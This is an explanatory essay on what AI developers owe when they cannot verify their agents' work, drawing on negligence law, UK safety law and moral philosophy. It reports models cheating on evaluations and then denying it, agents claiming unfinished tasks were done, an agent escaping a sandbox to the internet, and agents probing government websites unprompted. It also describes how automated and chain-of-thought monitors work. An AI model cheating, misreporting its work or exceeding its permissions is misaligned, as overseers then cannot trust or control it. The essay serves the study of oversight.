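# What AI developers owe when they cannot verify what their systems do

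## What it means to supervise a system nobody can fully check

AI systems now write software, run experiments and act on live computer systems in such volume that the people in charge of them cannot inspect each piece of work. Much of this work comes from *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without waiting for instructions each time. The companies that build the most capable systems rely on them heavily. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), states that by November 2026 the AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code entering the codebase of its developer, Anthropic.

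The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. But *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists among its field's open questions what happens when effective human oversight is impossible or infeasible. That question is partly technical, but it is also a moral question about what the people responsible for a system still owe when they cannot check it.

### Supervision and verification

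*Supervision*, or oversight, means watching what an AI system does, judging it, and being able to correct or stop it. Gaube and colleagues similarly define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when a risk calls for it. In their example, a radiologist works with software that flags bleeding in brain scans. To monitor the software, she needs to have the right information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority and skill to override a result, and an override has to be possible in the time available. If any of these conditions is missing, she isn't really supervising the software.

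*Verification* is narrower than supervision. It means establishing that a system's behaviour is correct or acceptable, using evidence that does not depend on the system's own word. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal supervises a learner but cannot verify what the learner will do at the next junction. An accountant can verify last year's books without supervising anyone.

The condition about the system's own word matters because AI agents readily describe their own work. An agent that hands over code usually explains what it did and why, and human reviewers tend to go along with the explanation, according to the trade news site Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). Such explanations can be false or incomplete. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, put five leading models through 475 test runs each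 and caught all five cheating. When its researchers asked about the cheating, the models admitted it and called it wrong less than half the time, as Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reported. AISI warned that its automated detector may have missed some cheating attempts.

Behaviour is *unverifiable* when the available overseers cannot verify it with the means they have. Whether behaviour is unverifiable therefore depends on who is checking it and what time and tools they have. A tired reviewer may be unable to verify a program that a specialist could verify in a week, or a testing tool in a minute. Calling behaviour unverifiable leaves open whether the overseers should have had better means, and much of the dispute about duty is over that question.

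A related term, *monitorability*, describes the system more than the people watching it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which overseers can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that several of the properties it depends on are weakening in recent models.

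### Five thousand changes a day

Suppose a company's AI agents submit 5,000 changes to its software every day, and its reviewers can properly read only 200. One change in 1,000, or about five a day, has a serious fault, such as a hole that would let an attacker in. The faulty changes look like the others, so the reviewers pick their 200 at random.

Each fault has a 200 in 5,000, or 4%, chance of being in the sample. The chance that none of the five is in it is about 0.96⁵, or roughly 82%. Reviewers who recognise every fault they read therefore have about an 18% chance of finding at least one of the day's faults. If they recognise only half, that chance drops to about 10%.

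Over a five-day week, reviewers who recognize every fault they read have a 64% chance of catching at least one, but on average they will catch only one of the 25 that arrive. After some months of random sampling, the company can estimate how often its agents go wrong, but sampling does very little to stop any particular fault. The reviewers would have to read about 2,250 changes a day for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of that day's five faults, and about 4,950, nearly all of them, for a 95% chance of seeing all five.

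The numbers are invented, but real ones are more lopsided. In August 2026, around 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Raj reported that September, in *AI is now building AI*, that automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that about 50 of those went to a human. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from such figures that people at Anthropic review at most about 0.0001% of agent activity.

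The comparison is loose. Anthropic's 50 cases come from monitoring agents for misconduct, which differs from reading code before it joins the product. They are also not a random sample, because automated monitors select them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that such a monitor is typically another advanced AI model, which reads the agent's actions and reasoning. A good monitor could raise the reviewers' odds in the example far above 18%, but the company would then be exposed to whatever the monitor misses, and still no human would read the other 4,800 changes.

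The example also leaves out everything an agent does while producing a change. A command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, therefore treat reviewing code and approving actions as separate kinds of checking. In their survey of 203 programmers, many who did one carefully did not do the other.

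### Five reasons why behaviour goes unchecked

One reason nobody can fully check these systems is the volume of their output. By June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on the code-hosting site GitHub (a pull request is a proposed change that a colleague can read before it joins the main code). *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026), which cites that figure, reviewed 50 documents about the strain on the pull-request system and found that 35 of them reported that reviewers cannot keep up. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an interview study in which one programmer's weekly output rose from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Of the agent-written pull requests examined in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), 61% had no recorded review, though some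 review may happen off the record.

Despite the volume of changes, the company in the example could read any one it chose. It could read all of them if it had 25 times as many reviewers or let its agents submit fewer. The question is how much a company would have to spend, or how much output it would have to give up, before it could fairly say it was unable to check everything rather than unwilling.

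Even an agent that does only one kind of task can act before anyone checks it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and how reversible an action is. Between those points, the agent acts without human approval. At the AI lab that *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes, the number of unreviewed actions grows with the length of the task, and some tasks last a day. Checking afterwards may be too late. Help Net Security reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's monitor reviewed internal coding sessions about 30 minutes after they ended. By August, according to Raj, an automated monitor checked every action on Anthropic's main platform before it went ahead. Holding agents to a human pace causes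 long delays. Claude sessions at Anthropic already spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, according to a company figure that Pistillo and colleagues repeat. Must a developer slow its agents down anyway, or is it enough to limit them to actions that somebody can undo?

More staff and more time do not help when reviewers lack the expertise to follow the work. A hospital manager cannot check a surgeon's technique by watching more operations. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI companies have acknowledged that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. Using agents may make this worse. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment in which programmers with coding agents did better on an initial task but understood the code less well. One question is whether a developer must find or train people who can follow the work, or give reviewers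 *scalable oversight*, meaning methods that let weaker overseers judge the work of more capable systems, usually with AI help. Another is what work the developer may give its agents in the meantime.

Hidden reasoning is a different obstacle, because an output can look sound even when the reasons behind it are bad. Many models write reasoning text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act, and overseers can read it for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends this practice but acknowledges that some misbehaviour escapes it. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four things overseers can examine: this reasoning text, a model's outward actions, its messages to other AI systems, and its internal activity as it computes. Under a design called latent reasoning, a model would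 reason entirely through that internal activity, leaving no chain of thought to read. Developers choose how a model is designed and trained. If their choices hide its reasoning, they face a charge of *self-made inability*, an inability caused by one's own earlier choices, like a drunk driver's inability to brake in time.

Some limits on verification hold in principle, regardless of resources. Rice's theorem, a 1950s result in the theory of computation, shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way. Tests cover finitely many situations, and a system in use will meet others. People can still prove things about particular programs, and the theorem is no excuse for leaving a readable change unread. But these limits are the clearest case for the principle that *ought implies can*, which holds that nobody is obliged to do what they are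 unable to do. If no possible effort could verify every behaviour of a system, nobody has a duty to verify every behaviour, though this leaves open whether anyone may rely on the system.

Several of the five reasons may apply to a developer at once. Which one it cites still matters, because a company short of reviewers has options that a company facing a mathematical limit does not.

### Who owes what

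Three parties recur in these arguments. The *developer* builds a system, the *deployer* puts it to use, and the *reviewer* is the person assigned to check it. When a bank uses an AI company's agents to sign up clients, the AI company is the developer, the bank is the deployer, and the reviewer may be a clerk who goes through the cases the software flags. In the code example, one company is both developer and deployer.

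Only the developer can retrain the model or change how it reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore asks developers to build the means of oversight, including ways for an agent to pause and ask for human input, and asks deployers to choose the ones that fit their operations. The parties also have different information. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises a US government report that found information gaps between the companies that provide models and those that deploy them. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) points out that the records of what a bank's agents did are held by several parties who do not share them. So the bank may be unable to verify something that the developer could. The clerk has the least power, and Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements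 that make people like her responsible for preventing harm they cannot prevent.

What any of them owes depends on the kind of duty. A *duty of effort* requires taking reasonable steps, as when a doctor owes her patient careful treatment but not a cure. A *duty of result* requires bringing about an outcome, as when a courier has promised to deliver a parcel by Friday. If the company with 5,000 changes has only a duty of effort, reading 200 of them carefully might be enough, provided that 200 is a reasonable number. If it has a duty to let no serious fault through, it fails almost every day, however hard the reviewers work.

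People who fail to do what others expected can defend themselves in several ways. An *exemption* means that no duty applied. A bystander who cannot swim, for example, has no duty to dive in after a drowning man. An *excuse* means that someone breached a duty but blaming them is unfair, as when a nurse misses a dose in the twentieth hour of a shift that her hospital would not let her leave. A *justification* means that the conduct was not wrong, as when a neighbour breaks a window to get a child out of a fire.

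"We could not check the other 4,800" can be any of these, and speakers do not always make clear which they intend. As an exemption, it means that reading those changes was never the company's job. As an excuse, it is an admission that the company fell short, which leaves room for apology and repair. As a justification, it is incomplete, because being unable to check the code is not enough to show that releasing it unread was right, and the company would have to add that the software was worth the risk.

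A company might escape blame for a fault that no reasonable effort would have found, and still have to explain it and pay for the damage. A driver who hits a cyclist while texting deserves *blame*. *Answerability* means being rightly asked to explain and justify what happened, whether or not one is to blame. For example, a head teacher owes parents an account of an accident on a school trip even if every teacher acted well. *Liability* is a legal obligation to bear the cost of harm. In many places, a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before.

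### Does the developer owe less because it can check less?

Suppose that a year earlier the same company's agents submitted 200 changes a day, and the same reviewers read every one. If the duty to supervise shrinks with the ability to supervise, the company has done its duty in both years. But careful reviewers would have let almost no serious faults through in the first year, and in the second they let through nearly five a day. Something seems to have gone wrong, yet there seems little point in telling people who can read 200 changes that they must read 5,000.

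There are five possible ways to resolve this problem. The first is to accept that a developer owes only the supervision it can provide, so a company that reads its 200 changes well has done all that anyone can ask of it. The second is stricter: nobody owes impossible supervision, but a developer must not deploy a system that nobody can supervise. The third is that the shortfall creates a duty to build the missing means of checking. The fourth is to focus on harm instead of supervision, so that the developer answers for the faults that get through whether or not it could have prevented them. The fifth is that human reviewers were the wrong safeguard to begin with, and that developers should put the effort into automated checks and limits on what an agent can do.

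## The view that duty ends where ability ends

The first of the five views rests on a principle most people accept in ordinary life, that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. A coastguard crew with one boat, for example, does no wrong by reaching only one of two wrecks. On this view, if only 200 of the day's 5,000 changes can be read, nobody does wrong by leaving the other 4,800 unread.

### Ought implies can

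The principle that ought implies can means that if someone ought to do something, they are able to do it. The view relies on the logically equivalent claim that if someone is unable to do something, they have no duty to do it. Philosophers usually credit the principle to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1793 that "duty commands nothing but what we can do". But Stern (2004), in *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'?*, found few passages where Kant relies on the principle and none where he argues for it. Roman lawyers had a version long before Kant, in the maxim *impossibilium nulla obligatio est* ("there is no obligation to do the impossible").

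The most plausible argument for the principle, according to Stern, is that it is unfair to blame people for what they could not control. If the day's worst fault is in change number 3,114, and the reviewers spent the day reviewing 200 other changes well, they could have found it only by luck.

Another argument is that duties are meant to help people decide what to do, and a rule that nobody can follow doesn't help. A reviewer ordered to read 5,000 changes in a day learns nothing from the order about which to read first. She will break the rule whatever she does, so she may stop caring how badly she breaks it. The philosopher James Griffin, whose work Stern discusses, goes further, holding that a moral standard beyond human capacities is not a standard at all.

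*I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas 2007) defends this view without appealing to blame or usefulness. Vranas argues that anyone with a duty to do something has a reason to do it, and that people can have reasons to do only what they can do, just as they can have reasons to believe only what they can believe. It follows that no one has a duty to do what they cannot do. Vranas admits that critics may dispute the second premise, but it is hard to say what a reason to lift a truck with one's bare hands would be.

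### What counts as being unable

For Vranas, "can" means having both the ability and the opportunity. Ability covers skill, physical capacity and knowledge. Opportunity means being in a situation that lets the agent use them. A chess player who could beat an opponent has no opportunity to do so if the opponent refuses to play. Reluctance and harm to the agent don't count as inability. Someone who cannot bring herself to reach into a cesspool for her wallet is still able to do it in this sense, and so is someone who would die doing it.

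A reviewer who does not understand the code lacks the ability to check it, and one who understands it but has 200 other changes to read lacks the opportunity. The company has both, because it could add reviewers or make fewer changes, though either would be expensive. Strictly applied, the principle therefore releases the individual reviewers from the duty but not their employer.

The Roman maxim is no broader, since it covered only what nobody could do (Faust, 2012, *Impossibility, Initial*). A man who sold something that belonged to someone else was still bound by the sale, even though he could not hand it over. A company with too few reviewers resembles that seller, because somebody could read the code.

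Even a real inability rarely leaves someone with nothing to do. Vranas describes a debtor who is on her way to repay a bank when a thief takes the money ten minutes before the deadline. She no longer has a duty to pay on time, but she must pay as soon as she can, perhaps with interest. Someone who has lost a friend's rare book, and can easily afford the only other copy, ought to buy it for the friend. By the same reasoning, a company that cannot read every change owes the best substitute within its power, which may be a good deal more than it does now. (An inability that the company brought on itself raises further problems.)

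The view helps the company only if its defenders extend "cannot" to include "cannot at a reasonable cost". That is sensible, since few people think a firm must spend without limit to catch every fault. But defenders then need a way to tell which costs are reasonable, a question courts have long worked on.

### How courts weigh the cost of care

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether a barge's owner should have had someone on board. The barge, the *Anna C*, was one of a group that broke loose from a Manhattan pier on the afternoon of 4 January 1944. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps had come to help and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. Its attendant had gone ashore the evening before.

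Judge Learned Hand wrote that the answer depended on three quantities: the probability *P* that a barge would break away, the size *L* of the resulting loss, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Under what lawyers now call the Learned Hand formula, an owner who omits a precaution is liable if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Under Hand's rule, people owe a precaution when its burden is less than the harm they can expect it to prevent. Hand did not require a constant watch. "The barge must not be the bargee's prison," he wrote, and he left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night. But because crews were constantly moving barges around the crowded wartime harbour, the court held that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

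The formula gives the company with 5,000 changes a definite answer once the costs are known. Suppose that reading a change costs $80 in reviewer time, and that each of the day's five serious faults does $20,000 of damage on average, or $100,000 in all. In the original example, the faulty changes looked like all the others. Suppose instead that the company knows roughly where a fault would do the most damage, because some changes affect passwords or payments while others rearrange menus. The riskiest 500 changes account for $80,000 of the expected harm. If reviewers recognise every fault they read, the sums are as follows.

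| What the reviewers read each day | Cost | Expected harm prevented | Does the company owe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 changes | $400,000 | $100,000 | No |
| 200 changes picked at random | $16,000 | $4,000 | No |
| The riskiest 500 | $40,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| The other 4,500 as well | a further $360,000 | a further $20,000 | No |

The company is right that it does not have to read all 5,000 changes, but its inability to do so does not excuse it from reading the riskiest 500. Its current practice also wastes money, because reading 200 random changes costs four times what it saves, the same ratio as reading all of them. The company falls short of what it owes as long as chance determines whether the riskiest changes are read, however hard its reviewers work.

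These results depend on estimates, and the company has an interest in underestimating the harm. A single fault that exposed a bank's customer records might do more damage than years of ordinary faults. If a fifth of the expected harm still came from changes outside the riskiest 500, the company would have a duty to read every change once the total expected harm passed $1.8 million a day, because the expected harm from the other 4,500 would then exceed the $360,000 it costs to read them.

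The duty also depends on how good the reviewers are. If they recognised only half of the faults they read, reading the riskiest 500 would prevent $40,000 of harm at a cost of $40,000, and the company would no longer have a duty to do it. A company should not be able to escape a duty by hiring worse reviewers, so a court would have to treat better reviewers and better tools as separate precautions, and ask what each would cost and how much harm it would prevent.

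### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

British safety law demands more. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The leading interpretation of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if those are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

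Under that test, an employer may have to take a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two extreme examples in *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable"). It says that spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not.

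Between those extremes HSE has no fixed formula, but its guidance on cost-benefit analysis mentions rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors have used. Under these, a safety measure can be required at a cost of up to three times its benefits where workers are at risk, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. Reading all 5,000 changes costs four times what it saves, so the company would not owe it under Hand's formula. But if the software controlled hospital drug pumps and faults endangered many patients, a British regulator might well require it.

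The ratio also depends on what the company already does, because HSE tells its inspectors to compare each option with the present situation. Going on to read every change has a ratio of four to one for a company that now reads 200 random changes, but 18 to one for a company that already reads the riskiest 500. The second ratio is too high even under the most demanding rule of thumb, so the more careful company could owe less additional reading than the less careful one.

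Under the same guidance, inspectors may not consider whether a particular firm can afford a precaution, so an AI start-up could not plead that it has less money than its rivals. When a precaution costs too much to apply everywhere, the firm may still owe it where the risk is high or the cost is low, which is the reasoning behind reading the riskiest 500.

The burden of proof may matter more than any of these ratios. Under Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the accused must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In 1975 a member of the UK Parliament asked for that burden to move to the prosecution. The minister Harold Walker refused, on the ground that defendants would already have had to consider which precautions were practicable. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that said it could not check its system would have to prove it. That would be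 appropriate because a developer knows what its monitors cost and what they miss, and the people its system harms usually do not.

British lawyers disagree about the word "grossly". In *Baker v Quantum*, a 2011 case about factory noise, a Supreme Court judge called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the Act (Nail, 2025, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*). Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* reported that the court required some disproportion, but not gross disproportion, and that all the judges left the burden of proof with employers. In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended a test of plain proportionality, which Nail's law firm had argued for. The UK government responded in March 2026 that it would define the term in law for the nuclear industry, aiming to finish by the end of the year. A stricter limit on costs would make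 the four-to-one case for reading everything much weaker.

### When the cost of checking has no limit

Courts have yet to settle what AI developers owe. In the United States, plaintiffs may allege a duty to ensure meaningful human oversight, among many other duties, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, expects negligence to be the main framework in England for harm from AI where no contract covers it. Judges may therefore have to apply tests like Hand's to systems that nobody can fully check.

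The lawyer Nanda Min Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (2026) that Hand's formula breaks down when a system outperforms the people overseeing it. His example is a hospital that buys a tool to find tumours of a kind nobody has seen before. The tool picks up patterns in the pixels that human eyes cannot see. A doctor could not verify a result by looking at the scan, however long they took, so the burden *B*, in Htin's words, "effectively approaches infinity". Since an infinite burden is never less than *P* × *L*, the hospital would never be negligent for failing to check.

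Developers cannot go through a neural network line by line as they would ordinary software. Htin argues that without a clear idea of what a reasonable developer would have done, courts tend to rely on hindsight and infer from the accident itself that someone was careless.

Htin prefers negligence law to strict liability (liability without fault), but he would change the burden of proof. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume that the developer had been negligent unless the developer showed that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework. *B* would then be the cost of complying with the standard, which is finite. He argues that developers should bear this burden because making a system easier to understand during training costs them less than overseeing an opaque one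 would cost all their customers.

The breakdown Htin describes affects only one precaution, a doctor's check of each result by eye, which has an infinite cost. The hospital could also order a biopsy when the tool flags a patient, compare the tool's past results with later diagnoses, or keep its usual reading of scans alongside the tool. Each of these has a finite cost that a court can weigh in the ordinary way, so a hospital that cannot check a result by eye may still be negligent for not checking it some other way. Htin's other proposals are similar. He would require deployers to train their staff for the system's failures, and both deployers and developers to monitor systems after release.

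His remedy has a different weakness, because it would let a developer rebut the presumption of negligence by documenting that it followed every step of a risk management standard. The developer could do this even if nobody can verify how the released system behaves, since the documents would be evidence about its procedures and might show very little about what the system does.

### What inability excuses

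The argument from blame does not show that duty ends where ability ends. Stern distinguishes judging a person from judging an act. Someone who could not have acted differently may escape blame even though what they did was wrong. That would give the company an excuse, but the view requires an exemption, meaning that no duty applied.

Stern similarly replies to the argument that impossible standards are pointless by saying that they may still inspire people, and that a statement can be true even if it serves no purpose. "Someone should read every change" is a useless instruction to a reviewer who has only eight hours, but it may still correctly describe what safe software requires, and her managers could use it to see how far short they are.

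Kant gives little support to a developer that claims its duty ends where its ability ends. On Stern's reading, Kant reasoned from duty to ability, arguing that because people ought to become better, they must be capable of it. He warned against determining moral duties by observing what people manage to do. A developer that works out its duties from how many reviewers it has is reasoning in the opposite direction.

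Vranas's argument is stronger because it is about duty itself and, if sound, would create a real exemption. But it exempts people only from acts they cannot perform. The company cannot read 5,000 changes today with its present staff, though it can obey a rule against releasing unread changes by releasing only the 200 it can read. The principle that ought implies can therefore does not excuse releasing the rest, and the case for a duty not to deploy begins with the company's ability to hold them back.

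Under German contract law since 2002, Faust explains, someone who promises something already impossible when the contract is made has no duty to perform, but must pay damages if they knew or should have known it was impossible. Since they never had a duty to perform, their fault depends on what they knew or should have known when they agreed. A developer would be in much the same position if it promised in a contract that people would review all of its agents' work, knowing that they could read only 4% of it.

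Defenders of the view can reply that weighing costs also covers the decision to deploy. Holding back a change is a precaution, and its burden is the value lost by not releasing the change. Once the company has read the riskiest 500 changes, the other 4,500 carry $20,000 of expected harm a day. If releasing them is worth more than that, it is permissible under Hand's formula. HSE also accepts in its guidance that risk never falls to zero unless the activity stops, and that in rare cases a business could not exist without a particular design, so inspectors cannot reject it.

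This reply is probably right for changes to menus. But it justifies the release by its benefits, not by the company's inability to read the changes, so a company with plenty of idle reviewers could make the same argument. The reply also depends on an estimate of the harm from changes that nobody has read, and there is less reason to trust that estimate the less anyone can verify.

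## The view that a system nobody can supervise must not be deployed

Someone who lights a bonfire in a dry field ought to stay until it is out. If she has a train to catch in ten minutes and cannot stay, most people would say that she must not light it. On this view, the same reasoning applies to AI systems, so a developer that cannot supervise a system must not deploy it.

### One duty, two ways to comply

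Let *D* mean that the developer deploys a system, and *S* that the developer supervises it. O(…) means that the developer ought to make the statement in parentheses true, → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not".

1. O(*D* → *S*). The developer ought to ensure that if it deploys the system, it supervises it.
2. *D* → *S* is false only when the developer deploys without supervising. The developer can therefore comply either by supervising or by not deploying.
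3. Supervising this system is impossible.
4. Not deploying is therefore the only way to comply.
5. Someone who has a duty, and only one way to fulfil it, ought to act in that way. So O(¬*D*): the developer ought not to deploy.

The developer can refrain from deploying, so the conclusion respects the principle that ought implies can.

The argument depends on applying the "ought" to the whole choice, as step 1 does. The alternative is to write the rule as *D* → O(*S*), meaning that a developer that deploys then has a duty to supervise. But if ought implies can and supervision is impossible, O(*S*) is false, and the rule then implies that the developer has not deployed, which may be plainly untrue. Anyone who prefers this version has to add "if it can", which turns the rule into the first view, that duty ends where ability ends. The rule would then also clear the woman who lit the fire and caught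 her train, because by then she could not stay. That verdict is hard to accept, which is a good reason to prefer the version in step 1.

Step 3 is true of fewer systems than it may seem. The company with 5,000 changes a day can supervise 200 of them, so under this argument it may release those 200 but must not release the other 4,800 unread. Only a system that no available overseer could supervise at any volume has to stay out of use altogether. There may be more such systems in future. LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* quotes a letter in which the AI Security Institute warns that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

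Step 1 needs a defence too, because people put many things into the world that nobody watches. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) offers one based on roles. A driver must guard against collisions, and a surgeon against harm during an operation, whether or not they ever agreed to. On this view, someone who sets an AI agent to work has a similar obligation to guard against the harm it may do. The argument is plausible, but it supports a duty to guard against harm, and supervision is only one way to do that. If something else would protect people from a system equally well, step 1 is false for that system.

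### What a developer owes after deploying anyway

If the woman lights the fire and then remembers her train, she still has a duty to put the fire out or, failing that, to find someone to watch it. Philosophers call duties that arise from breaching another duty *contrary-to-duty obligations*. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that they are hard to express in logic.

Suppose a developer that deploys a system it cannot supervise (*D*) should at least limit what the system can do (*C*). The obvious way to write this duty is O(*D* → *C*). But an "if … then" statement of this kind is true whenever its first part is false, so *D* → *C* is true whenever a developer does not deploy, whatever *C* stands for. Once O(¬*D*) holds, O(*D* → *C*) follows, but so does a "duty" to delete all the records if one deploys, so the formula gives no useful guidance to a developer that has already deployed.

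Many logicians instead write O(*C* | *D*), which means that *C* holds in the best situations where *D* holds. The underlying ranking puts not deploying first, deploying with limits second, and deploying without limits last. A developer that has breached the duty not to deploy must therefore limit the system, but the limits do not make the deployment permissible.

Such a developer's first duty is usually to withdraw the system, because every further day of unsupervised use adds to the breach. That requires a working way to stop it. In September 2026, an OpenAI system that was training in a supposedly sealed environment got onto the internet and sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, but the training run did not stop automatically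 as expected, and someone took more than two hours to stop it by hand. The queries were harmless ("What is the capital of France"), but a two-hour delay would matter if an agent were doing damage.

Sometimes a developer cannot withdraw a system because it has already published the model for anyone to download. In other cases withdrawal would do more harm than good, for example when a hospital has come to depend on the system. The developer should then restrict what it can, warn the people at risk, and keep records that would let others work out what happened. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI warned the US agencies after its agents acted on their websites in ways nobody had asked for. If harm follows, the people affected have a right to demand an answer, and Baum and colleagues argue that they keep this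 right even when nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed. A developer with no justification or excuse can still acknowledge what it did and apologise.

### Oversight before the agent acts

How much the derivation forbids depends on what counts as supervising. If it means checking every action, hardly anyone could deploy an agent. Baum and colleagues propose a less demanding standard, which they illustrate with the head of a research group who lets an agent manage her correspondence. The agent handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies and declining meetings. If she had to approve each action, she would lose the time she hoped to save. But over a week the agent declines a series of meetings, each for a sensible reason, and most of them are with students who wanted her supervision. By the time anyone could see the pattern, the students have gone without help.

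Their answer is *anticipatory oversight*, which the person in charge exercises mainly before the agent acts. She writes terms that state what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh (such as her commitment to her students), and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she compares what it did with these terms and revises them. The refused students would show her that she had left out a priority, and she would add it to the next version. She still intervenes during the work, but only in the situations the terms specify.

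This is real oversight only if the system meets three conditions. It must let her express the terms as reasons that allow for exceptions, because a closed list of rules would not capture what she cares about. Its records must let a person compare its conduct with the terms, so a million machine-readable justifications that no human can read would not be enough. Her revisions must take effect reliably and soon, without retraining the model each time.

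Baum and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent should not be deployed until it can meet these conditions. They treat waiting as part of the duty to oversee rather than as a separate duty, in line with the derivation, in which a single duty can be met in two ways. They think present agents probably fall short. Their evidence includes a study in which researchers attacked working agents to find their weaknesses and recorded eleven kinds of failure. In some cases, agents reported that they had completed a task when they had not.

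That study shows that some agents cannot yet be trusted to follow their terms, which is weaker than showing that no high-risk agent can. The argument is also narrower than its conclusion suggests. It concerns one person supervising one or more agents, and its proponents say it would need further work to cover institutions, or agents that negotiate with one another. It therefore does not cover an AI company with tens of thousands of agents, though it is hard to see why a company should owe less care than a professor. The proponents leave open whether deploying such an agent would also break the EU's AI Act, which requires oversight in proportion to a system's risk, autonomy and context.

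The company with 5,000 changes might meet this standard without reading them all. It could bar its agents from touching passwords and payments without approval, and check its daily sample of 200 for patterns, which samples are good for finding. But it would have to act on what it found. Baum and colleagues warn that written terms and regular inspections can become "oversight theatre", and they do not count terms and inspections kept up only for show as compliance. A company that could do no more than that would still have to not deploy its agents.

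### Building, internal use and release

Several public statements take some form of this view, but they differ on what should be stopped. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) is about deployment. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, spoke about release in October 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes him. A third statement, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, is about development. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and Hardin (2026) sets out its text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

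| Statement | Systems covered | What should not happen | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Superintelligent systems | Deployment | The developer can "robustly align and control them" |
| UK AI minister, October 2026 | The most powerful AI systems | Release | The developer can adequately control the risks |
| Call for a prohibition, October 2025 | Superintelligence | Development | Scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports it |

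All three require control, which is not quite the same as supervision. A developer that could confine a system securely but not follow its work might satisfy the minister. His words were also advice with no legal force. The following month, the UK's prime minister proposed four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). They include being able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, but not a ban on deploying systems for which nobody can do that.

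OpenAI limits its rule to superintelligent systems, and in the same post asks for minimal extra regulation of almost all deployments of today's technology. In July 2023 the company wrote that humans would not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, and that its existing alignment methods, which rely on such supervision, would not scale to superintelligence. Combined with its rule, this commits OpenAI to waiting to deploy such systems until better methods exist.

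The call for a prohibition depends heavily on what "superintelligence" means. Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement's background text, reproduced in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at most tasks but failed badly at a few would meet Hardin's definition but not the statement's. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, says that the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense and simply requires adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the first condition, but the second could keep the prohibition in place even if every scientist agreed that the technology was safe. The second condition must therefore rest on the public's right to consent, not on anyone's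 inability to supervise.

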